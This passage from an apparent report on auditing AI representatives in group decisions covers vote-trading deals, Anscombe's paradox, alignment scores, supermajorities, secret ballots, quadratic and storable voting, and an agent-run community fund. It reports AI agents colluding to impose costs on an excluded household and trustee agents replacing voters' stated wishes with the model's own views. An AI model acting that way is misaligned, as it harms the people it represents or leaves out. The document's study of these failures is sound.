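When repairs are worth 5, the rule causes no loss and the deal between A and B causes a loss of 2. When they are worth 8, the rule causes a loss of 6 and the same deal recovers 4. A ban on deals would therefore help the first building and hurt the second. The totals don't show that household C loses 6 in both buildings, so the auditor should also report the payoff of the worst-off member.

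The agent that misread its interview recorded repair c as worth 1 to A instead of -3. With repairs worth 5, its vote lowers the total to -1 even without a deal. If the agents of A and B also trade votes, all three repairs pass and the total falls to -3. The misreading accounts for 1 of the 3 points lost, and the trade accounts for the other 2.

An auditor who relies on this comparison can also misidentify the cause of a loss. Suppose A's agent knows which repairs A opposes but thinks A would lose 6 from repair b, when the true loss is 3. It votes as A would on each repair, so the no-deal result is correct. But the agent wrongly calculates that a trade with B would leave A worse off by 1, so it refuses and may trade with C instead. Household B, rather than C, then loses 6 because of a representation error that affects the result only once agents make deals. To catch such errors, the auditor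 can rerun the bargaining with the members' true payoffs in the agents' instructions.

People trade votes too, as in the example of the farmers and their roads. Before blaming AI agents for a harmful trade, the auditor should consider whether the members would have made the same trade themselves.

#### Collecting the numbers

To calculate the best feasible result, the auditor needs each member's payoff from every outcome, on a scale that allows payoffs to be added, such as money. The sincere result comes from private ballots, which members should fill in before they see how their agents voted. To get the no-deal result, the auditor reruns the vote with saved copies of the agents and messages switched off. Both results that come from agents' votes need several runs.

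Averaging those runs can hide a loss. If each pair of households is equally likely to trade, every household averages about -0.7 when repairs are worth 5 and about 1.3 when they are worth 8, but one household loses 6 in every run. For a single decision, that loss matters more than the averages. The averages better describe how the members fare if the building makes many such decisions and the losing household changes each time.

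Representation can also help members, because agents may bargain better than the people they represent. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, with help from a Gemini 2.5 Flash agent. In each game, the agent could act as an advisor that suggested moves, a coach that commented on the player's own plan, or a delegate that moved for the player. The researchers measured the groups' gains as a share of the largest possible gain and compared that share with the 54% that groups without AI had reached in an earlier experiment.

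Groups with access to the delegate gained about 8 percentage points more than groups without AI. The advisor added less than 1 point and the coach less than 3. None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Although groups with the delegate gained the most, 44% of participants said they would choose the advisor for another game, and 19% said they would choose the delegate. The time limit may have favoured the delegate, since the agent took about 10 seconds of each 60-second turn, leaving people less time to consider its advice.

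The experimenters set the value of every chip, so the agent could not misread a person's preferences. The study therefore tests how well an agent bargains but not how faithfully it represents someone.

### How a majority can lose most of the votes

In the building, two households that gained outvoted C. A majority of members can also lose on most issues, even when every agent is faithful and the majority on each issue wins the vote. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described this paradox in *On Frustration of the Majority by Fulfilment of the Majority's Will* (1976).

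Suppose five members vote yes (Y) or no (N) on three issues. Their preferences are YNN, NYN, NNY, YYY and YYY. On each issue, three members want yes, so the result is YYY. This matches 9 of the 15 individual preferences, the most any combination of results can match. But the first three members each lose on two of the three issues.

If those three care equally about every issue, they can all do better by agreeing to vote no on everything. Each gives up the one issue they won and wins the other two. They are a minimal winning coalition, and the package they impose, NNN, matches only 6 preferences. The four results are 9, 9, 9 and 6, so the deal reduces the group's total by 3 matches.

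This coalition raises the number of members who win on most issues from two to three, so an auditor who counted satisfied members would approve of it. But the other two members go from winning on every issue to winning on none.

The coalition is also unstable. Bernholz and Miller's result about vote trades implies a cycle here, and the table shows it: a majority prefers each package to the one above it, and a majority also prefers NNN to YYY, which completes the cycle.

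| Package | Matches for members 1, 2 and 3 | Matches for members 4 and 5 | Total | Who prefers it to the package above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YYY | 1, 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 9 | |
| NNN | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 6 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| YNN | 3, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 7 | 1, 4 and 5 |
| YYN | 2, 2, 0 | 2, 2 | 8 | 2, 4 and 5 |
| YYY | 1, 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 9 | 3, 4 and 5 |

*Anscombe's paradox and the rule of three-fourths*, by Wagner (1983), shows that the paradox cannot occur if the majorities average at least three-quarters of the votes. Members are then on the losing side in at most a quarter of all the individual votes. The paradox requires more than a quarter, because more than half the members must each lose on more than half the issues. In the example, the majorities average only 60%.

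The paradox also can't occur if every pair of members disagrees on less than about 41% of the issues, according to a proof cited in *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023). An auditor can check both conditions from the sincere ballots before looking for a coalition.

Ballots don't record how much each issue matters, though, and *Condorcet Winners and Anscombes Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) points out that people often disagree about this. If each of the first three members cares more about the issue they won than about the other two combined, none of them would gain by joining the coalition. Agents that know only their members' yes-or-no answers could still form it, leaving all five members worse off or no better off.

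 The first three would each lose the issue they cared about most, and the other two would lose everything.

### Scoring alignment and capability

The four results measure what happened to the group. To find out which agents contributed to it, an auditor can use four measures that Sourbut and colleagues define for delegation games. Each runs from 0 to 1.

- Individual alignment compares the payoffs an agent pursues with its member's payoffs, ignoring differences of scale. In the version used in their experiments, it depends only on the correlation r between the two sets of payoffs, and equals 1 − √((1 − r)/2). Identical preferences score 1, unrelated ones 0.29 and opposite ones 0.
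- Individual capability is where an agent's payoff falls between the worst and the best it could have got, given what the others did.
- Collective alignment measures how closely the agents' preferences match the group's total payoff. It is 1 only if all the agents want the same thing.
- Collective capability measures how far the agents get from the worst equilibrium towards the best feasible total.

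When repairs are worth 5, the agent that thinks repair c is worth 1 has a correlation of 0.80 with its member across the eight packages, which gives an alignment of 0.68. The agent that overestimates the cost of repair b scores 0.84. Its error is smaller by this measure, but the error can still shift a loss of 6 from C to B.

An agent can lower its capability score by keeping a deal. If A's agent keeps its promise to vote for repair b, A gets 2. Given the other agents' votes, A could have got anything from -6 to 5, so the agent's capability is 8/11, or 0.73. It would have scored 1 by breaking its promise. An auditor should therefore check for a deal before treating a low score as incompetence.

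The same trade scores higher on collective capability when the repairs are worth more. If all three agents vote the same way on a repair, no agent can change the result alone, so every package is an equilibrium. With repairs worth 5, the worst total is -3 and the best is 0, so the trade's total of -2 scores 1/3. With repairs worth 8, the worst is 0 and the best is 6, so the trade's total of 4 scores 2/3. Neither score reflects C's loss of 6.

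#### Why perfect agents are not enough

Members can get a bad result even when each agent is perfectly aligned and capable, as in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 100 and 1. Sourbut and colleagues prove that nearly identical preferences don't guarantee a good result either. In one family of games, collective alignment can be arbitrarily close to 1, yet welfare at the only equilibrium is close to the lowest possible. They also construct games in which small individual mistakes add up to nearly the worst possible outcome.

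Even agents that cooperate perfectly can choose the wrong outcome if they measure payoffs on different scales. Suppose A's agent doubles all of A's gains and losses when it records them. It still ranks every outcome as A does, so its alignment is 1. Suppose also that the three agents choose the package with the highest recorded total. Repair a gives A a gain of 5 and the others a combined loss of 6, but A's gain is recorded as 10, so the agents approve the repair although the true total is -1. The outcome is efficient in the limited sense that no other package would make every household better off, but it favours A because A's agent exaggerates.

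An auditor can estimate alignment fairly easily from a sample of outcomes and the payoffs to agents and members. Capability is harder to estimate, because an agent that always plays badly never reveals what it could have achieved. Sourbut and colleagues show how to estimate upper limits on capability from observations of the agents acting both alone and together, if no payoff is negative. The no-deal and final runs could supply these observations.

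### Would the outcome have been the same?

A simple way to measure representation error is to count how often an agent votes as its member would, as the Stanford class did when it found a 62% match. But agents can match 98 of 100 members and still reverse a 51 to 49 vote, if the two wrong votes were both cast for members of the majority. Agents can also make many mistakes without changing the result.

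In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) judge representatives by the group's outcome. An agent is a good representative if replacing the person with the agent leaves everyone's expected payoff the same. It doesn't have to use the person's words, because many differences in wording don't affect the outcome, but a slight difference in meaning may grow as the discussion goes on.

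They tested this with records of 1,662 group discussions in the United Kingdom. In each, three to five people wrote opinions on a political question, an AI mediator drafted a consensus statement, the people criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained language models on some of these discussions. In the rest, they replaced either one person's critique or everyone's with the models' versions, and had the mediator revise the draft again.

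A separate model estimated how much each person would agree with the new statement. Estimated agreement was clearly lower when untrained models wrote the critiques, but changed little or not at all when trained models wrote them. In one example, a person had warned that too severe a wealth tax would drive rich people away. The larger trained model's critique included the same warning, while the smaller one's only agreed with the draft and praised its nuance.

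Replacing one critique changed the statement much less than replacing all of them, and the researchers observed that their mediator tends to disregard outlying critiques. An unfaithful agent could pass the test because the mediator disregards its critique. An auditor should replace agents one at a time and then all together, and repeat the test in small groups, where each vote counts for more.

The result also depends on the rule, since the agent that overestimates the cost of repair b would pass a test without deals but fail one with them. Jarrett and colleagues tested only the critique stage, and no person rated the new statements. They present their models as tools for simulating decisions, not as replacements for the people accountable for those decisions.

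#### Distance from a member's budget

When the outcome is a budget, the auditor can directly measure its distance from each member's preferred budget. Anthis and colleagues add up the differences between the two budgets across all priorities, halve the sum and subtract the result from 100 to get a similarity score. If a member wants to divide a budget 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group chooses 25 for each priority, the differences add up to 40 and the similarity is 80.

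In the trials with invented members, the group's budget was closer to what a member wanted when that member's agent wrote longer messages, spoke later or stated the member's preferences in numbers. Exaggerating the numbers also helped, but less than stating them accurately. Among the five models, agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those on Mistral Large had the least.

Because the researchers assigned these features at random, the differences don't reflect what the members wanted. An auditor can likewise check whether similarity scores depend on the model or the speaking order. A low score alone doesn't show that an agent misrepresented its member, since the rest of the group may have outvoted that member.

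### Following wishes or judging interests

So far, a faithful agent has been one that does what its member would have wanted. Political theorists call such a representative a delegate, as opposed to a trustee, who uses their own judgement about what is good for the people they represent. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested how much an AI agent's votes depend on which of these roles it takes.

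The researchers generated profiles of 100 American voters and gave them to four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. As a delegate, a model predicted how the voter would vote on a policy. As a trustee, it estimated how good a yes or no vote would be for the voter in the short and long term, and software combined the estimates into a vote. They also asked each model for its own view without a profile.

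On contested policies, trustees that gave most weight to the long term moved towards the model's own view.

| Model | Delegate votes that match the model's own view | Trustee votes that match it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. In an assembly, this would turn a divided membership into a near-unanimous bloc without any deal. Agreement with the model's view on contested policies rose from 19% to almost 62% among Republican profiles but fell slightly among Democratic profiles, from 92% to 86%.

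The argument for trustees is that they also moved towards expert opinion where experts largely agree. Support for limiting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75% to nearly 100%. But on all these policies, the models' own views already matched the experts', so the study can't show whether the trustees reached the expert position by reasoning or just defaulted to the model's view.

The voters were invented, so nobody could check whether the delegates predicted their votes correctly or the trustees served their interests. The models are also no longer current. Still, an auditor needs to know which role an agent had before calling its vote an error. If members asked for a trustee, the auditor should separately report the distance from their stated wishes and the distance from a measure of their interests that they accepted in advance.

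### Members who hold back or exaggerate

An agent may also misrepresent its member because the member told it too little. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, model two members who each decide how much to tell their agent. An agent that knows nothing about its member assumes a typical preference. The more the member reveals, the closer the agent gets to the member's true preference, but revealing more takes effort. The group's decision is the average of what the two agents ask for.

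Suppose the decision is a monthly payment and the agents assume 30 unless told otherwise. We can calculate what the members will do by measuring payments in tens and using the cost of effort from Chen and colleagues' numerical examples.

| What the two members want | How much each reveals | Payment with agents | Payment if members take part directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 60 | 67%, 67% | 50 | 60 |
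| 60 and 0 | 89%, 89% | 30 | 30 |
| 60 and 35 | 81%, 0% | 42 | 47.5 |

Using agents instead of taking part directly hurts members most here when they agree. Each relies on the other's agent to raise the payment, so both reveal too little and the payment ends up 10 below what they both want. Members who disagree reveal more because each has to counter the other, and their agents' errors cancel out.

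In the last row, the member who wants 35 says nothing and still benefits from the other agent's imperfect knowledge. The payment ends up 7 away from that member's preference instead of 12.5. Chen and colleagues prove that using agents instead of participating directly can benefit one member but never reduces the group's combined loss from missing its members' preferences. Agents can still be worthwhile if they save enough effort.

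Members in this model can withhold information but can't exaggerate their positions, though in practice they might when positions are averaged. A member might also tell its agent to refuse any share below 30 when five agents divide 100. The others may have to give in under unanimity if they believe the threat, but under majority rule a proposer can leave that agent out and seek votes from agents who will accept less. Under both rules, the agent's instructions no longer match its member's true payoffs, so it scores below 1 on individual alignment even though it does exactly what the member asked.

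To separate a member's strategic instructions from an agent's mistakes, the auditor can compare the interview with a private ballot that doesn't affect the decision. If the agent followed the interview but the ballot differs from it, the member may have been bargaining in the interview, or may have answered the ballot carelessly because nothing depended on it.

### When members have no settled view

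All these measures assume that members know what they want, but often they don't, especially on unfamiliar questions, and they may form a view only during the discussion. In a study by Anthis and colleagues, 746 people divided a budget among four priorities before and after each process. Their own budgets changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they joined the discussion themselves and 13.9 points when an agent represented them.

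Everyone went through some process between the two answers, so the study can't show how much of the change was inconsistency. But if a group's budget is 14 points away from a member's earlier answer, the member's own later answer may be at least that far from it too, so the distance shouldn't all be counted as representation error.

When a member is undecided, one option is for the agent to act as a trustee and work out what the member ought to want. Fulay and colleagues' results suggest this is risky, because on contested questions the agent may supply the model's view. The auditor can instead look for conclusions that hold across all the answers a member might reasonably give.

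In the building, for example, A and B gain from their trade if each repair is worth more than 3 to its own household, but the total rises only if each is worth more than 6. If both households say that a repair is worth between 4 and 5, the auditor can conclude that the trade lowers the total without knowing the exact value. If they say between 5 and 8, the auditor can't tell whether the total rises or falls. Household C's loss of 6 comes from its costs for the two repairs, so it doesn't depend on how much A and B value them.

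The auditor can also ask members the same questions twice, a week apart, and repeat the four-way comparison with each set of answers. If deals lower the total with both sets, the finding holds whichever set is accurate. If deals lower the total with one set and raise it with the other, the auditor should report that their effect is uncertain.

Agents can fail in ways that don't depend on anyone's preferences. Fulay and colleagues wrote an opposite version of every policy and found that GPT-4o mini's support for some policies, such as tariffs, depended on the wording. An agent that votes for both a proposal and its opposite isn't representing any view. The auditor can test every agent with such pairs, and can also show members the votes their agents cast and ask whether they accept them. Even a member who had no opinion beforehand may recognise a vote they would never have cast.

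## Choosing voting and bargaining rules

A designer can decide what to change once an auditor knows whether a loss comes from the voting rule, the agents or their deals. Few of the rules below have been tried with AI representatives. Each one that blocks a harmful coalition also makes some good decisions harder to reach.

### How many votes a decision should need

Unanimity stops the households of A and B from imposing costs on C. When a repair is worth 5 to its own household, every package of repairs leaves at least one household with a net loss, so nothing passes. When a repair is worth 8, the only package all three agents would accept is all three repairs, which gives each household a net gain of 2. Somebody has to propose the repairs together, because each one fails on its own.

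Ali recounted the ballots from the majority-rule games as if every deal had required all three votes. All 15 deals that reduced a group's points would have failed. But when Ali's agents actually played under unanimity, they rarely found a compromise.

Under unanimity, each agent has a veto, so it can hold out for more. Suppose repairs are worth 8 and side payments are possible. A's agent could refuse the full package unless the other households pay A 1.5 each. Each of them would still be 0.5 above the fallback, so their agents might agree. But if B's agent makes the same demand, A and B each want 5 out of a total of 6, and the package fails. Ali also cites experiments with groups of three people in which unanimity could delay agreement.

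When every agent must accept a plan, mistakes become a bigger problem as the assembly grows. Suppose a plan benefits every member, but each agent independently has a 2% chance of wrongly rejecting it. The chance that all n agents accept is 0.98ⁿ, which is 0.55 for 30 agents and 0.13 for 100. If the agents share a model and always err together, the plan passes 98% of the time, however many there are.

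An operator can rescue many of these plans by contacting the members whose agents voted no. In an assembly of 100, only two agents on average have made this mistake, so the operator has few people to ask. Repeating the vote is less reliable, because an agent that misread its interview will reject the plan every time.

#### Supermajorities

A supermajority rule requires more than half the votes but fewer than all of them. Suppose the building has 100 households, and each repair still costs the other households a total of 6, split equally. A coalition with exactly enough votes passes one repair for each of its members. The second and third columns of the table show what each household inside and outside the coalition gets.

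| Votes needed | Repair worth 5: inside, outside | Repair worth 8: inside, outside | Chance that a plan good for everyone passes, with 2% errors | No votes needed to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 1.97, -3.09 | 4.97, -3.09 | over 99.9% | 50 |
| 67 | 1.00, -4.06 | 4.00, -4.06 | over 99.9% | 34 |
| 84 | no coalition gains | 2.97, -5.09 | over 99.9% | 17 |
| 100 | no coalition gains | 2.00, nobody outside | 13% | 1 |

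A threshold of 84 votes stops the harmful trades, because any coalition large enough to win would have to pay so much of the cost of its own repairs that it would lose overall, even if its members could pay each other. A worthwhile proposal can also still pass if up to 16 members reject it by mistake.

The threshold needed to stop harmful trades depends on the payoffs, which a designer rarely knows in advance. If a repair were worth 5.9 to its own household, the threshold would have to be 99. When repairs are worth 8, a higher threshold leaves out fewer households, but each household left out loses more because it pays towards more repairs.

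High thresholds also make it cheaper to buy a veto. In a group of 100 voters, someone who wants to block a proposal needs 50 no votes under a simple majority but only 17 if passing it takes 84 votes. *Voting Squared Quadratic Voting in Democratic Politics* (2015) lists supermajorities among the remedies for majority tyranny that go wrong, for example by creating gridlock or corruption.

A supermajority therefore suits a large assembly whose agents make occasional mistakes, while unanimity suits a small one where a member could suffer a serious loss. Neither rule protects people without a vote. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026), a theoretical paper on binding agreements, points out that a coalition of all the agents may be efficient for the people they represent but a cartel for everyone else. For example, if the agents of all the landlords in a town agree unanimously to raise rents,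 the decision satisfies both rules even though the tenants had no vote.

The designer also has to decide how many votes it takes to end the discussion. In a game in *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), votes from 66% of the agents were enough to stop, but the honest agents won only if they had all proposed the same number. An assembly with this stopping rule could end the discussion before the last few agents agree. If a decision requires unanimity, a lower threshold for ending the discussion will often trigger the fallback sooner.

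### Who puts proposals to the vote

A fixed agenda setter is easy to monitor, because everyone knows who is responsible for the proposals, but it is also very powerful. Suppose five agents divide 100 by majority vote, and the same agent proposes in every round. Let x be the share that each of the other four expects from another round. The proposer needs two of their votes, so it offers x to two of them and nothing to the rest. Each of the four has a one-in-two chance of being offered x, so its expected share is x/2. This must equal x, so x is 0 and the proposer keeps all 100.

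Raising the threshold doesn't solve this if agents lose anything by waiting. Under unanimity with a discount factor of 0.9, the proposer offers all four agents 0.9x, so x must equal 0.9x, and x is again 0.

If the proposer is drawn at random before each round, as in Baron and Ferejohn's model, every agent gets the same share on average. This is fair if the assembly makes many similar decisions. In a single large decision, two members still get nothing. Fixed rotation spreads turns more evenly than a random draw, but agents can exploit an order they know. A designer can prevent this by shuffling the order and revealing each name only when that agent's turn comes.

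The designer could instead let any agent put a compromise to the vote. This might help because in Ali's games, one agent requested a plan that would have benefited everyone, but it usually didn't reach the ballot. Nobody has tested whether agents would use this right well.

This right works best with a high threshold. In the building where repairs are worth 8, C's agent could propose all three repairs. Under majority rule, the agents of A and B would vote against it, because their trade gives their households more. Under unanimity, they can't pass that trade, so they have reason to accept C's proposal.

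More proposals also create more opportunities for cycles under majority rule, so the designer should set a closing time and hold a final vote between the last surviving proposal and the fallback. Under unanimity, cycles can't happen if agents vote for their members' interests, because every change has to leave all members better off. But if several compromises could pass, the first one put to a vote may win and block another that some members prefer, so agents should see all the proposals before voting on any.

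### Deals, receipts and secret ballots

A designer who allows deals has to decide who can see them. If agents must register each deal publicly before a vote, those left out of a deal can object or make a better offer, and auditors don't have to infer deals from the ballots. But someone who wants to buy votes can then see which agents will trade theirs and for what.

Secret ballots make votes harder to buy because, as *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026) explains, a buyer needs some way to verify how the seller voted. Vote buying was common in Western countries until the last century, and *An Overview of End-to-End Verifiable Voting Systems* (2016) describes how it led to the secret ballot. Early designs for electronic voting weakened this protection by giving each voter a receipt for tracking their vote on a public board. In 1994 Josh Benaloh and Dwight Tuinstra pointed out that voters could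 use the receipt to prove to a buyer how they had voted. They proposed that a voting system should be receipt-free, meaning it gives voters no such proof.

In an assembly of AI representatives, members need to see how their agents voted to catch one like the agent in the Stanford class that voted against all its student's preferences. But anything that proves the vote to the member can also prove it to someone buying votes.

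Researchers on electronic voting have proposed several ways to reconcile checking with secrecy:

- A receipt that the voter can fake is useless to a buyer, as *Intelligo ut Confido* (2024) notes. In the Selene system, votes appear in public next to tracking numbers, and each voter privately learns their own number. In principle, the voter can show a buyer somebody else's number instead. A version that *Towards end-to-end verifiable online voting* (2019) describes did not achieve this, because it sent information by email and gave voters no way to create the false evidence.
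- A voter can cast a new ballot that replaces the old one, which makes the first receipt worthless. But *Design of Distributed Voting Systems* (2017) points out that a voter who wants to check the new ballot gets a new receipt, so a buyer can wait for the last one.
- Under a scheme in *Secure Remote Voting Using Paper Ballots* (2008), each voter gets two ballots, opens one to test that it is valid, and casts the other. This tests whether the system records votes correctly. It wouldn't tell a member whether an agent chose the right side.

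An auditor could compare an AI agent's secret votes with the member's private answers and report only a total, such as a match on 17 of 20 issues. The member would learn whether the agent is generally faithful, while someone who bought one vote would learn very little about how it was cast. Nobody has tested this arrangement, and it requires members to trust the auditor.

Secret ballots won't stop a buyer who pays by result, because the buyer can promise ten agents a payment if a proposal passes and never check their votes. Under unanimity, the buyer knows that all ten voted for the proposal if it passes. Secrecy is also pointless if the assembly's own software enforces vote trades, as in the Stanford legislature, because the buyer is already guaranteed the votes. In that case, it makes more sense to publish the deals and let members see how their agents voted.

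#### Which promises to enforce

Binding promises protect harmful trades as well as agreements that help everyone. A designer could avoid protecting the harmful trades by enforcing a deal only if the agents of all affected members sign it.

If the building votes on one repair at a time and the agents can't combine repairs without everyone's consent, the trade between A and B is unenforceable, so B's agent has no reason to rely on A's promise. In the building where repairs are worth 8, all three agents can still sign a binding deal to pass all the repairs, which gives every household 2. The rule therefore prevents the harmful trade and permits the beneficial agreement, even though each repair needs only two votes.

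It works less well if the agents meet every year, because fear of retaliation may hold A and B to an unenforceable deal. In a large assembly, requiring every signature also brings back hold-outs and errors.

Members also need a way to leave a binding deal, in case an agent has made a mistake or circumstances change. *Does the grand coalition form?* studies agreements that agents can't easily leave, but notes that its model has no mistakes, private information or change. If leaving requires unanimous consent, a member whose agent misread the interview could be trapped. A designer could let members cancel a deal within a short period, before any agent has voted on it.

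#### Side payments

Payments let the winners compensate the losers. In the building where repairs are worth 8, A and B could each pay 3 to household C for accepting repairs a and b. A and B would then have payoffs of 2 each, and C would have a payoff of 0, which is no worse than before.

But payments also give agents a reason to make threats. C's agent would pay up to 6 to stop A and B from passing their repairs, so A's agent can profit by threatening a trade even if it would rather not make one. If the payments are in money, richer members can also buy more influence. Giving every member an equal budget of tokens avoids this only if members can't buy more tokens outside the assembly.

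### Votes that show how much a member cares

Under ordinary voting, an agent can't show that one repair matters more to its household than another. Quadratic voting lets it cast several votes on an issue, but each extra vote uses more credits than the last. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) analyses a version in which every agent gets the same number of credits and spends x² credits to cast x votes, so one vote uses 1 credit, two use 4 and three use 9. Votes against an option use as many credits as votes for it.

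An agent that thinks each vote is equally likely to matter should spread its votes in proportion to what its member would gain or lose. Suppose three households each want a repair that would bring them a gain of 8 and a loss of 3 to each of the others. Each agent casts 8 votes for its own household's repair and 3 against each of the other two, which uses 8² + 3² + 3² = 82 credits. If every household has 82 credits and votes this way, each repair gets 8 votes in favour and 6 against, so all three pass.

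If a repair is worth 5 and each household has 43 credits, each agent can cast 5 votes for its household's repair and 3 against each of the others. Each repair then fails by 5 votes to 6. Quadratic voting therefore reaches the best total in both buildings, while ordinary voting on each repair rejects every repair in both buildings.

#### What colluding agents gain

This result holds only if the agents don't make deals. When repairs are worth 8, the agents of A and B can agree to support each other's repairs and oppose repair c.

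| Household | Votes on repair a | Votes on repair b | Votes on repair c | Credits spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | -5 | 57 |
| B | 4 | 4 | -5 | 57 |
| C | -3 | -3 | 8 | 82 |
| Result | 5 | 5 | -2 | |

Repairs a and b pass and c fails, so the payoffs change from (2, 2, 2) to (5, 5, -6). Even if C's agent spent its whole budget on repair c, it could cast only 9 votes for it, fewer than the pair's 10 against. In the building where repairs are worth 5, A and B can each spend 41 of their 43 credits to cast 4 votes for each of their two repairs and 3 against repair c. They then get 2 each and C loses 6, just as under ordinary majority rule.

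Colluders gain an extra advantage because each additional vote for a project takes more credits than the last. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* for two voters who each care about a different project. Suppose each voter has 100 credits. If each spends all 100 on their own project, each project gets √100 = 10 votes. If each splits their credits equally between the two projects, each project gets 2 × √50, or about 14.1 votes. Colluding therefore gives each voter's project √2 times as many votes for the same number of credits.

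Larger groups gain more. In an example from *Enhancing Decentralization in Blockchain Decision-Making Through Quadratic Voting and Its Generalization* (2025), three voters with three credits each can collude to raise the votes for each of their proposals from √3 to 3. In general, n colluders can multiply each proposal's votes by √n, so a service that controls 16 members' agents and credits could quadruple the votes for each member's favourite project without negotiating.

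Georgescu and colleagues also ask when colluders have reason to cooperate if none will spend more credits to do so. Suppose one agent would cast 8 votes on repair a and another would cast 8 on repair b, for 64 credits each. If both instead cast 4 votes on each repair, the totals stay the same but each agent spends only 32 credits, so neither needs a side payment.

Each colluder can still cheat by taking the other's support and spending its own credits as before. Yu and colleagues expect this to discourage collusion unless the same voters meet repeatedly, so they propose replacing the voters regularly. A designer can do this for a committee drawn from a larger group, though the committee loses some expertise. Replacing voters is harder in an assembly where every member is entitled to an agent.

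Yu and colleagues also simulated 10,000 funding rounds with 133 voters and 374 projects. When a few voters colluded, quadratic voting changed the distribution of money less than two other rules, which funded projects by the mean or median of the voters' allocations. But a few colluders among 133 voters can't change much, so the simulation doesn't show that quadratic voting can withstand a large bloc. The comparison of the rules under attacks by groups of projects is also hard to interpret, because in the published formulas, voters outside those groups keep their real preferences under quadratic voting but give almost nothing to any project under the other two rules.

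*Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money* (2021) concludes that collusion appears impossible to avoid in voting, even when no voter can gain by lying on their own. A designer should therefore choose quadratic voting because it lets voters express strong preferences, and limit deals between voters in another way.

#### Storable votes

With storable votes, each agent gets a fixed stock of votes and decides how many to cast on each decision. Each vote cast uses up exactly one from the stock, so colluders can't create extra votes by spreading them among themselves.

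The drawback is that agents have less reason to spread their votes according to how much they care. Suppose each household has three votes to divide among the three repairs. An agent that thinks every vote is equally likely to matter casts all three for its own repair. If every agent does this, all the repairs pass 3 to 0, which leaves everyone 2 better off if each repair is worth 8 but 1 worse off if each is worth 5.

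A and B can still exclude C. A's and B's agents each cast one vote for their own repair and two against repair c. Repair c then loses 3 to 4 even if C's agent casts all three of its votes for it, which leaves repairs a and b unopposed, so both pass.

People seem able to use storable votes reasonably well. In laboratory experiments by Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, voters spent more votes on decisions that mattered more to them. They didn't follow the theoretically optimal strategies, but the results were almost as efficient as the theory predicted.

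*Democracy and Intensity of Preferences* (Casella and Sanchez, 2017) compared storable votes and quadratic voting using the views of two samples of California residents on four ballot proposals. In simulations, both produced higher expected welfare than majority voting, according to *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting. An Experiment on Four California Propositions*, a discussion paper on the study. Quadratic voting did better on average, but it more often let a minority win when the majority had more to lose. These results come from people's stated preferences and have not been repeated with AI agents that can make deals.

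### Rules without bargaining

A designer can also remove the bargaining stage. In June 2026, the Agent Village trial used this approach to spend a community fund at Edge Esmeralda, a month-long gathering in California. Residents created AI representatives called Sims through Simocracy, a tool for group decisions. The team's session page for DWeb Camp (2026) describes a Sim as a short written brief on what an agent cares about, how it talks and what it knows. Anyone can write one in about ten minutes.

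According to Cosmos Institute, residents created 82 Sims and put forward 35 proposals. The process then had four steps:

1. Each participating Sim evaluated the proposals independently and explained its reasoning in writing.
2. For each proposal, it drew a curve showing how much value it expected from each additional amount of money.
3. Software called the S-Process combined the curves to allocate $1,000. Simocracy's *Bhutan AI Residency · 2026* (2026) describes the software as allocating the budget greedily in small steps, which means that each small amount goes wherever it adds the most value at that point.
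4. A public ledger recorded the decision, and the process repeated until ten rounds had allocated $10,000.

The money went to projects that included 3D-printer filament, a sauna, a fellowship and a bucket hat made from recycled fishing nets. There was also $10,000 in matching funds.

The Sims made their evaluations separately, so they couldn't trade votes or threaten each other during a round. No Sim could control the agenda by choosing the only proposal on the ballot. A project also didn't need a majority, because it could receive money after the first few hundred dollars had met another project's most urgent need.

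Even if Sims evaluate proposals independently, two residents can agree beforehand to tell their Sims to praise each other's proposals. The ten rounds give them time to return favours, and Simocracy makes every Sim's reasoning and vote public, so a vote buyer can check that a Sim voted as agreed. Sims that share a model may also favour the same kind of project without any agreement.

#### What false reports can do

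A member can also gain by exaggerating. Suppose ten Sims report how much they value spending the last $100 in a round on the sauna or on the filament, and the optimizer picks the option with the higher total. Nine Sims report 6 for the sauna and 5 for the filament. The tenth Sim's true values are 6 for the sauna and 8 for the filament. If it reports them, the sauna wins by 60 to 53. If it reports 16 for the filament instead, the filament wins by 61 to 60. Capping reports at 10 doesn't prevent this, because the Sim can report 10 for the filament and 0 for the sauna, and the filament wins by 55 to 54.

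Using the median instead of the sum would reduce the effect of one extreme value here, but it can cause sudden jumps in other cases. In an example from Yu and colleagues, four reports are 0 and four are 100, so the mean and the median are both 50. One more report of 0 lowers the mean to about 44 and the median to 0.

#### Who made the final decision

Simocracy describes a process in which a Sim reports back and its member confirms the decision, but in the village trial the ledger recorded the allocation without members confirming it first. One owner said the Sim had voted "pretty much how I would have", while another corrected one of its votes. Two comments are too few to show how faithful the Sims were overall, and Cosmos Institute reports no comparison with a group of residents deciding for themselves.

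The original S-Process involved people much more closely. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's “S-process” for making grant recommendations* describes six human recommenders and the funders working with the software over a series of meetings. Recommenders have to declare conflicts of interest, and the funders have the final say. Cosmos Institute acknowledges that an assembly like the village's still needs rules for withdrawal, appeal and recusal. Recusal rules would stop a Sim from evaluating a proposal in which its member has a personal interest.

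The trial shows that independent agents can produce a complete budget quickly. It was a single run with small stakes, so it doesn't show whether the method would still work if members tried hard to manipulate it.

### Safeguards while the assembly runs

#### One agent per person

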